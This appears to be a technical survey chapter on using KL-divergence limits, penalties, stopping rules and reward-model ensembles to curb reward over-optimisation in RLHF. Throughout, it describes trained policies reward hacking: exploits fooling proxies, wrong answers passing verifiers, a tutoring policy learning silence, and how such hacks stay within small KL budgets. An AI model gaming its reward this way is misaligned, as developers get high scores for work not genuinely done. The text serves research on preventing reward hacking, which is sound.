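Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write the problem with a limit K in this form, where p is the policy, q the reference policy and r the proxy reward:

maximise E[ r(y) ] subject to KL(p ‖ q) ≤ K

If p can be any distribution over responses, this problem has the same solution as a KL penalty with a suitable coefficient β. The argument has four steps:

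1. The average reward is linear in the probabilities p(y), and KL divergence is convex in them. Mixing two policies that respect the limit therefore gives another policy that respects it.
2. The reference policy has a KL divergence of zero, so at least one policy lies strictly inside the limit. This is known as Slater's condition, and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) relies on it for a closely related KL limit.
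3. Under these two conditions, a standard theorem guarantees a number β, zero or greater, such that the best policy within the limit also maximises E[ r(y) ] − β · ( KL(p ‖ q) − K ).
4. The term βK is the same for every policy, so it can be dropped. What remains is the objective with a KL penalty.

The earlier exploit example shows how a KL limit corresponds to a penalty coefficient β. The reference policy uses the exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit earns 1 more reward than an honest answer. A limit of 0.077 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5, which uses the exploit in 6.9% of responses. A limit of 1.61 nats corresponds to β of about 0.22, and the policy then uses the exploit in half of its responses. Any limit above 4.6 nats has no effect, because even a policy that always uses the exploit is within it.

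However, the matching β depends on the rewards. Suppose the exploit turns out to earn 10 more than an honest answer. The optimal policy now uses the exploit almost every time if β is fixed at 0.5, but still only 6.9% of the time if the limit is fixed at 0.077 nats. So a limit has an advantage when the developer doesn't know how large the errors in the reward are. An adaptive penalty gets some of this advantage by changing β to hold KL divergence near a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes this practice as common.

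Neither stopping at a KL limit nor penalising KL corrects the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training over a smaller set of policies still maximises a flawed proxy, and argues for improving the reward signal instead.

### Why the equivalence fails in training

The theorem compares two optima, but a run that stops partway has not reached an optimum. It ends with whatever policy training had produced when KL divergence crossed the limit, and many different policies have the same KL divergence.

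Suppose the updates shift the policy from American to British spelling by chance, and the reward model scores both spellings equally. A KL penalty pushes the spelling back, because the change increases the penalty without raising the reward. Without a penalty, the shift remains and uses up part of the KL limit. At the same KL divergence, the penalised policy should therefore have the higher proxy reward, because less of its divergence comes from changes that don't raise that reward. Whether it also has the higher gold reward depends on whether the extra proxy reward reflects a real improvement in the outputs.

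The convexity in the first step of the argument also fails for a neural network. The developer can adjust only the network's weights, and there may be no weights that produce a mixture of two distributions, even if the network can produce each of them separately.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared reference resets with a schedule that kept the original reference policy and divided β by 2 in the second stage of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. If every stage reached its optimum, the two methods would produce the same policy. In the experiment, lowering β worked clearly better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. Training for more steps between resets also gave more gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the path training takes can affect how good the policy is at a given KL divergence.

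KL divergence can also rise and then fall during a run. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) used PPO with an ordinary KL penalty to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to write positive film reviews. When they plotted reward against KL divergence over the run, the curve formed a hook, because KL divergence went too high and then came down as training converged. They warn that an early-stopping rule "may trigger too early in such a case".

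A limit at the final KL value would have stopped this run while its KL was still rising, with a worse policy than the one it later reached at the same KL. Spreading the reward over the tokens of a response made the path smoother. The hook is a particular hazard for developers who combine a penalty with a limit, since the limit may end the run just before the penalty brings KL back down.

### Gold reward as a function of KL

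Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question in 2022. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

The policies were GPT-3 models, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues trained them with PPO against each proxy, normally with no KL penalty, and tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell, and this formula fitted the curve:

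R(d) = d · ( α − β · ln d )

R is the gold reward gained since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. Using the square root follows *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which found that reward during RLHF rose roughly in proportion to d. For small changes to a policy, reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, and KL divergence changes in proportion to the square of that size.

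The constant α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β shrank as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore lets the policy reach a higher KL divergence before the gold reward peaks. Policy size mattered much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a developer could find a KL limit on a small policy and use it on a larger one, though the evidence comes from only two sizes.

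A KL limit chosen for one optimisation method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so even n = 60,000 gives only about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement and needed more KL to over-optimise. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is an inadequate measure for comparing the amount of optimisation between methods. They also note that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL divergence.

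In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later fitted the formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence did about as well. The runs with the weakest restraint reached their best quality after a quarter of the data and then declined, so one full pass through the data would have been far too long.

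Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty to the reward and varied its strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score still depended only on KL divergence. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL value, but the gold score there was the same as when a run without a penalty reached that value. They describe the effect as "akin to early stopping".

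At the same KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than policies trained without one, but their gold scores were no better. The gap between proxy and gold scores was therefore wider with the penalty. A developer watching the proxy score would have thought the penalty was producing better policies.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO is also designed to keep each new policy close to the previous one, which slows drift from the initial policy. In their runs, this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

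In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the proxy curves undermine a simple reading of the result. If penalised and early-stopped policies have different proxy scores at the same KL divergence, they are different policies that just happen to get the same gold score. The reader argued that the gold scores couldn't stay equal as proxies improved, because if a proxy nearly matched the gold model, the policy with the higher proxy score would also have the higher gold score.

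One of the three researchers replied but had no firm explanation. They guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL value and that the extra steps do something odd, possibly exploiting the proxy further in a way that would vanish with better reward models. They added that some other hyperparameters had not produced the result, though it had appeared again in other environments. In answer to another question, they said that the claim of equivalence was based on seeing the gold curves overlap, and that they had no figures at hand for the KL distance between the two kinds of policy.

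The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to improve on a well-placed stop, but weaker evidence that it generally does. Ackermann and colleagues' results with resets show that the relationship between KL and gold reward can change with the method. But later work has also found cases in which a penalty adds little once quality has started to fall. *ARMOR* (2026) describes resuming training from the best checkpoint of such a run, using that checkpoint as the new reference policy and trying a range of KL coefficients. The penalty was not enough to make training both stable and improving, so a developer who kept the best checkpoint would have lost little.

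### What a misplaced limit costs

The formula can be used to calculate how much gold reward is lost by stopping at the wrong point. The gold reward peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. If α is 1.5 and β is 0.5, the peak is at ln d = 2, so d is about 7.39 and the KL divergence is about 54.6 nats. The gold reward there is 7.39 × (1.5 − 0.5 × 2), or about 3.69.

| KL at the stop | Multiple of the best KL | Gold reward | Share of the peak |
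|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.1 | 2.51 | 68% |
| 27.3 | 0.5 | 3.52 | 95% |
| 54.6 | 1 | 3.69 | 100% |
| 109.2 | 2 | 3.41 | 92% |
| 403.4 | 7.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 546 | 10 | −1.77 | −48% |

The last column doesn't depend on α or β. The share of the peak is s · (1 − ln s), where s is the square root of the multiple in the second column.

Setting the KL limit too high or too low by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the improvement. A limit ten times too low still keeps two thirds of it, but one ten times too high leaves the model worse than it was before training. A developer who is very unsure where the peak lies should therefore set the limit low.

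In a run without a penalty, d (the square root of KL) grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so reaching ten times the best KL takes only 3.2 times as many steps as reaching the best KL. A policy that peaks at step 1,000 would be back at its starting quality by about step 2,700.

The peak is also easy to misjudge, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. If the true β were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the best KL would be 20 nats, and if it were 0.4, the best KL would be 245 nats. A limit left at 54.6 nats would still capture a little over 80% of the available improvement in both cases, because the curve is flat near its peak.

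*Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy calculation with a similar pattern. The true reward, which equals the proxy minus a penalty that grows steadily during training, peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Over 400 simulated runs with noisy measurements, stopping on the true reward ended training at step 9.2 on average, with a reward of 0.560. Stopping when the proxy levelled off ended it at step 19.0 on average, with a reward of 0.547, which avoided most of the loss even though the proxy is a poor signal.

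But the best stopping point came much earlier when the proxy was less accurate. It moved from step 22 to step 2 as the hidden penalty grew from 0.08 to 0.45 per unit of training progress. A limit chosen for one reward may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same policy and training method.

The choice of KL divergence can affect more than gold reward on the training task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* studies models that will be fine-tuned again after safety training. Its safety training adjusts β until the policy reaches a chosen KL divergence, so the penalty in effect imposes a limit. Among KL values below the paper's threshold, larger ones produced models that stayed safer after the later fine-tuning.

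Fitting the formula is also circular, because it requires gold scores from a run that has gone past its peak, or close enough to extrapolate to it. A developer who can collect those scores during every run could use them directly to decide when to stop. The formula is most useful when gold scores are expensive and a developer can measure them once, on a small policy, and reuse the resulting KL limit.

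### Setting the limit from the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they could not describe the relationship as neatly as the effect of reward-model size. Aouad and colleagues took up this question in September 2026. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may drift by K nats, their result is that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

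√( min( ln M, K ) )

The gain is limited by the information in the data or the permitted drift, whichever is smaller. This result assumes that each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve. A policy that may drift by only K nats cannot pick out the best responses very reliably. M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws improves only with the square root of ln M.

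So the KL limit K should grow in step with ln M. A smaller limit gives up possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Under this rule, ten times as much data raises the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship empirically with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the data for that proxy barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

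These experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy. Selection and reweighting use KL much more efficiently than reinforcement learning does. The logarithm is a useful guide to how slowly a limit should rise with more data, but the 2.3-nat figure should not be copied into a PPO run.

Collecting new comparisons during training may justify a much higher KL limit. Gao and colleagues considered a developer who divides a run into k equal parts and trains a new reward model for each part on fresh comparisons. If the fitted constants stay the same and the distances d add up, the best total KL is k² times larger and the peak gold reward is k times larger. With the constants used above and two reward models, the peak would move from 54.6 to 218 nats and the gold reward would double to 7.39. Gao and colleagues did not test this scaling and expect it to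 fail beyond some number of rounds.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

All these methods estimate where the gold reward will peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead proves that a particular stopping rule prevents the gold reward from falling, as long as the developer knows how wrong the proxy could be.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of policies. The proxy's error is the angle between its direction and that of the gold reward. The developer must supply an upper bound on this angle, θ.

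At first, training can move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, for example because it already never takes some action, and its path has to bend. Each unit of movement then earns less proxy reward. Once the path is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's direction, it could be more than 90° away from the gold reward's direction, and the gold reward could be falling. The rule is to stop before an update if

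proxy reward gained ÷ distance moved < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

With θ at 30°, training stops when the rate of gain from movement falls below half of its maximum. With θ at 10°, training can continue until the rate falls below 17% of the maximum. The rule doesn't require measuring the gold reward during training.

The guarantee depends completely on θ. If the true angle is larger than the developer's bound, the policy may deteriorate as much as it would with no restraint. The proof that the stopping point is the best one for the worst case also assumes that the rate of gain falls steadily during training. This assumption is less critical, because if it is false, the rule may stop at a worse point than necessary, but the gold reward still won't fall.

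Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Gold reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as some gold reward within the angle could decline, even if the actual one would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

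They also derive a penalty for the same worst case. It grows with the part of the policy's behaviour that is perpendicular to the proxy's direction. The penalty's optimum is the best of all possible policies, whereas the stopping rule is limited to the policies that training passes through.

Applying the stopping rule to a language model would be difficult. There are too many possible situations to calculate the distances exactly, so a developer would have to estimate them from samples and get θ from expensive judgements of real quality. The nearest simple substitute would be to stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of √KL declines, although √KL is not the distance used in the proof. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with √KL while the gold score was falling, so this substitute would have given little warning.

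## Why distance from the starting model can miss reward hacking

KL divergence doesn't show whether the responses have become better or worse, so a developer can choose a KL penalty's β or a KL limit carefully and still miss reward hacking.

### The cost of a hack in nats

Suppose a hack has probability q under the reference policy, counting every response that uses it, however worded. If training raises that probability to w and changes nothing else about the policy, the KL divergence is

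KL = w · ln(w/q) + (1 − w) · ln[ (1 − w)/(1 − q) ]

If the policy always uses the hack, w is 1 and the distance from the reference policy is ln(1/q). For a hack that the reference policy produces once in a million responses, that is 13.8 nats. The distance grows slowly as the hack gets rarer, so a hack a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 nats.

Occasional use of a hack adds much less KL divergence, at most about w · ln(1/q), where w is the fraction of responses that use the hack and q is its probability under the starting model. For a one-in-a-billion hack used in 1% of responses, this bound is 0.21 nats, and the exact divergence is 0.15 nats.

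| Hack's frequency under the reference policy | Always used | Used 10% of the time | Used 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 1.75 | 0.15 |

In the earlier worked example, the best KL limit was 54.6 nats. A policy could use a one-in-a-billion hack in every response and still be more than 30 nats below that limit.

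Harmless changes can move a policy just as far from the reference policy. If the reference policy uses a table in one of every million responses, a policy that always uses one is also 13.8 nats away. A limit of 10 nats would stop the run that produced this policy, but not a run in which the policy hacks 1% of the time.

Averaging can make a hack even harder to notice. Averaged over a 1,000-token response, 13.8 nats is only 0.014 nats per token. If the hack works on one prompt in a hundred, the policy can use it on all of those prompts while the average KL divergence over all prompts stays at about 0.14 nats.

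### Distance without direction

With a pass/fail verifier, a KL penalty doesn't change what fraction of accepted responses are hacks, at least at the optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) shows why. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and every accepted response has the same reward. If the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 8% of the time and with an accepted hack 2% of the time, a fifth of its accepted responses are hacks, and the same is true of the optimal policy at every value of β.

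Actual training can raise or lower the share of accepted responses that are hacks, because all prompts share the same weights. Rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt can make it more likely on others, while prompts on which the verifier rejects it have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Hacks initially made up 12.8% of accepted responses. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them, the average rose to 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

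*Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives what a KL penalty does guarantee. If training starts at the reference policy with a pass rate of A and follows the exact gradient, then

KL ≤ (1 − A)/β

change in hack probability ≤ √(KL/2)

The second line, a case of Pinsker's inequality, applies to both increases and decreases. It guarantees that the pass rate changes by at most 10 percentage points only if KL divergence stays below 0.02 nats. For a model that starts with a 50% pass rate, the first line guarantees a KL divergence that low only if β is at least 25. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, so the guarantee is useless at the coefficients developers report.

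The paper also proves that no method can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses if its only information about correctness comes from the verifier. Two worlds could have the same verifier, yet the accepted responses that are correct in one could be hacks in the other. Training would produce identical records in both, so any correction would make identical updates. An update that reduces hacks in one world would therefore reduce correct responses in the other. A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference policy, so it would also be the same in both worlds.

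This is a worst-case result, and a penalty may still work on a particular task. It assumes that the verifier stays fixed and the developer knows nothing else about which responses are correct. But the gap between acceptance and correctness can be large. In the paper's digit-replacement task, the prompts contained a hint that was wrong except for the part the verifier checked. After 20 rounds of GRPO, a small Qwen model passed the verifier 99.4% of the time and was correct 2.2% of the time. With a correction based on true labels for a quarter of the accepted responses, the model was correct 95.2% of the time.

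Sometimes no penalty weight favours the intended behaviour. Suppose the intended improvement gains 0.2 in proxy reward at 5 nats from the starting model, while a hack gains 1 at 14 nats. The improvement outweighs its penalty only if the penalty weight is below 0.04, but it beats the hack only if the weight is above 0.089.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this problem in four small simulated worlds. In each, the researchers trained a safe starting policy, a hacking policy and a policy that maximised the true reward, then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the true-reward policy first. In two worlds, no run had such a weight when the researchers measured distance by KL divergence. In the other two, the proportion of runs with a suitable weight ranged from none to all, depending on the world and on how the policies chose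 their actions. The distances were based on how often policies visited each situation, so the numbers don't carry over directly to language models.

### Rare responses with enormous rewards

A hack can gain even more reward for the same distance from the starting model if its reward has no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. Their results depend on how quickly the probability of a score under the reference policy falls as scores become more extreme. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential.

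With light-tailed rewards, a KL limit also limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL limit does. With heavy-tailed rewards, some policy can exceed any chosen average reward while staying within any KL limit, however small.

The proof for heavy tails gives a little probability to a very rare response with a very high reward. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³:

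1. A reward above 1,000 has a chance of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds about 10 or more to the average reward and costs 0.15 nats.
2. A reward above a million has a chance of one in 10¹⁸. Raising this to 0.001% also adds about 10 or more, but costs only 0.0003 nats.
3. Higher thresholds bring the cost as close to zero as desired, for the same gain in reward.

If the reward were light-tailed, with a chance e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the first two steps would require moving 9.9 and 10.0 nats from the starting model. Choosing rarer responses would no longer reduce the distance needed for the gain.

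If the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, the policies in this construction can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

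Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would increase the distance from that model by 13.35 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03.

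This is somewhat reassuring about the most extreme failure, at least for those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A verifier that awards only 0 or 1 avoids that failure entirely because its rewards are bounded. Light-tailed or bounded rewards still don't prevent ordinary reward hacking, and everything in the table above still applies.

The paper also has a more hopeful theorem, in which weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. It requires the errors to be light-tailed and independent of utility, and they probably aren't independent in practice. Suppose only mediocre responses have large errors, in both directions, while very good and very bad responses are scored accurately. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong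 optimisation selects mediocre responses. The paper suggests that dependence between error and utility may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation with reward models that were probably light-tailed.

Measuring distance with Rényi divergence of order 2 can prevent the unlimited gains. This divergence is the logarithm of the sum of p(y)²/q(y) over all responses, so it grows very quickly when the policy makes a rare response much more common. In the numbered example, it is 11.5 nats for the first step and 18.4 for the second, so getting the gain from rarer responses requires a larger divergence.

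*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence caps the gain in proxy reward for a broad family of heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to powers of up to 10. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties.

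*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues for a closely related measure, chi-squared divergence, which is never smaller than KL divergence. It shows that a chi-squared penalty can offset the error from training a reward model on limited data. The developer still has to choose β well, because too small a value allows over-optimisation and too large a value keeps the policy from improving. Neither measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones, so both penalise rare answers more heavily than common ones, even when the rare answers are good.

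### When the reference policy is an imitation

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from the reference policy, which only imitates the people whose text it learned from. Many developers hope the penalty will keep the model behaving like those people, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can be extremely far from the people's behavior even when it is very close to the imitation.

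Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but an imitator trained on that person's behaviour gives it a probability of 0.5% because the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule the action out. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator looks excellent. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the action that the person never would.

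Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument is as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's behaviour well.
2. Change it so that it behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises the reward.
3. The two programs agree on all past data, so no amount of that data can favour one over the other. The imitator gives the changed program less weight only because it is longer.
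4. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the changed program is only slightly longer. The imitator therefore gives it meaningful weight, and a policy that switches to maximising reward after the event has only a small KL divergence from the imitator.

The bound on that divergence doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and it does so extremely slowly.

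Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference policy. They first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and stronger penalties prevented the policy from learning at all. So they built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

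With either budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used little more of it, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than those of the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time.

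A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in about 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore their students even that often in real conversations, so the policy was probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. Lengthening the conversation with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, and when that budget was 20 nats, silence became more frequent. A developer monitoring KL divergence per token would have seen a lower value in the longer conversations, even though the behaviour was just as bad or worse.

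The experiment shows that a policy can switch to a simple, inhuman pattern with a small KL budget. It does not fully test the theorem, because Mixtral is not the idealised imitator and the training was too weak to find the kind of strategy the theorem describes.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference policy instead. It uses several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it. If one model gives an action a probability of 1% and another gives it zero, the reference policy gives it zero. No policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy can then take that action. As long as the set includes the correct model of the person, any policy within the KL limit of the reference policy is also within that limit of the person.

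The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. In theory these requests become rare over time, but people must stay available to answer them. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference policy for a large model. An ensemble might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic. Restricting a model to what people might do could also limit how far it surpasses them.

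### Shortcuts already in the reference policy

A good reference policy can contain shortcuts too. In the *ARMOR* experiments, the reference policy was the best checkpoint from a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in test performance. With β at 1, performance stayed stable but stopped improving.

The researchers attribute the decline to the direction in which the penalty measures KL divergence. KL(p ‖ q) averages over the policy's own responses, so it penalises responses the reference policy rarely gives but does little to stop the policy from abandoning the reference policy's other good responses.

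For example, suppose the reference policy q uses ten methods equally often and the new policy p uses one of them 99.9% of the time. KL(p ‖ q) is 2.3 nats and can't go much higher, even if the other nine methods disappear. KL(q ‖ p) is already 5.9 nats and would grow without limit as the probabilities of those nine methods approached zero. In the experiment, a stronger penalty greatly reduced KL(p ‖ q) but had much less effect on KL(q ‖ p). This is consistent with the policy settling on a few shortcuts the reference policy already used.

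The failure in *ARMOR* is closer to overfitting than to reward hacking in the usual sense, because the reward was for correct answers in both training and testing. It is still relevant because adopting a hack that the reference policy already uses would move the model just as little from that policy. The method that worked better in these experiments added a correct response from the reference policy to every group of training samples and changed how the updates used them. It raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 37.1% to 43.0%.

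### What KL divergence is still good for

A developer can calculate KL divergence on every batch with little compute, using only the probabilities from two models and no human labels or second judge. It works well for catching gross drift, such as a policy that starts producing gibberish or repeating one phrase.

A low value also guarantees a limit on how common a rare behaviour can become. If a policy is 2 nats from the reference policy, a behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a billion responses can appear in at most about 11% of the policy's responses. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know what the behaviour is. It is a weak guarantee if one harmful response is already too many, but it does rule out a very rare hack appearing in nearly every response.

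Some alternatives to KL divergence are worse. Total variation distance measures only how much probability has moved, so making a hack 1 percentage point more common adds 0.01, however rare the hack was before. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that anything impossible under the reference policy stays impossible.

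KL penalties can also improve results, as one did for the larger model in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with a judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a divergence penalty can do better than maximising the proxy alone, but that getting near the best possible result requires either a good reference policy or a good proxy. If the reference policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the model performing poorly, while a weak one still lets it exploit the proxy.

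## Disagreement among reward models as a penalty and as a trigger

KL divergence doesn't show whether the reward model still scores the policy's responses accurately. A developer who trains several reward models can check this more directly by comparing their scores for the same response. If the scores are far apart, at least some must be wrong. The developer can subtract the spread from the reward, as a soft penalty, or stop training when the spread grows too large.

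### Why reward models agree on some responses and not others

Two reward models trained on the same human preferences, but from different random weights, end up giving similar scores to responses like those in the data, because wrong scores there increase the training loss. Nothing in training brings their scores together on responses unlike any in the data, so each model extrapolates in a way that depends on accidents such as its initial weights and the order of its training examples.

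Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this effect. They pretrained T5, an older language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On new examples from the same data, their accuracy was nearly identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement also grew during RLHF, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

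Comparing raw scores from different reward models can be misleading, because preference data determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score a reward model gives for one prompt doesn't change its predictions about which response people prefer. Two models can therefore rank all responses identically and still appear to disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

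### Three ways to combine five scores

The simplest ensemble reward is the mean of the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the minimum instead. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

reward = mean − λ · variance

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies all three to invented scores from five reward models, with λ at 0.5.

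| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 1.88 | 0.36 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 3.00 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 2.99 |

In the second row, the scores add up to 6.5, so the mean is 1.3. The squared distances from the mean are 1.00, 0.64, 0.36, 0.09 and 7.29, which average 1.88. Subtracting half of that average, 0.94, from the mean leaves 0.36.

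Training on the mean favours this exploit over the sound answer, because a single score of 4.0 outweighs four low ones. The minimum favours the sound answer, and so does the uncertainty-weighted reward, but only if λ is above about 0.16. All three methods favour the exploit that gets a high score from every reward model.

Taking the minimum score needs no tuning, but one model's mistakenly low score is enough to give a good answer a low reward. The right λ for the variance penalty depends on the reward scale. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so keeping the same balance requires halving λ.

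### How well the penalties work

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three methods in a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Five proxy reward models learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of their data. Each proxy had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

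The first experiments used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three ensemble methods improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, optimising for the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but optimising for the minimum or the uncertainty-weighted reward did not.

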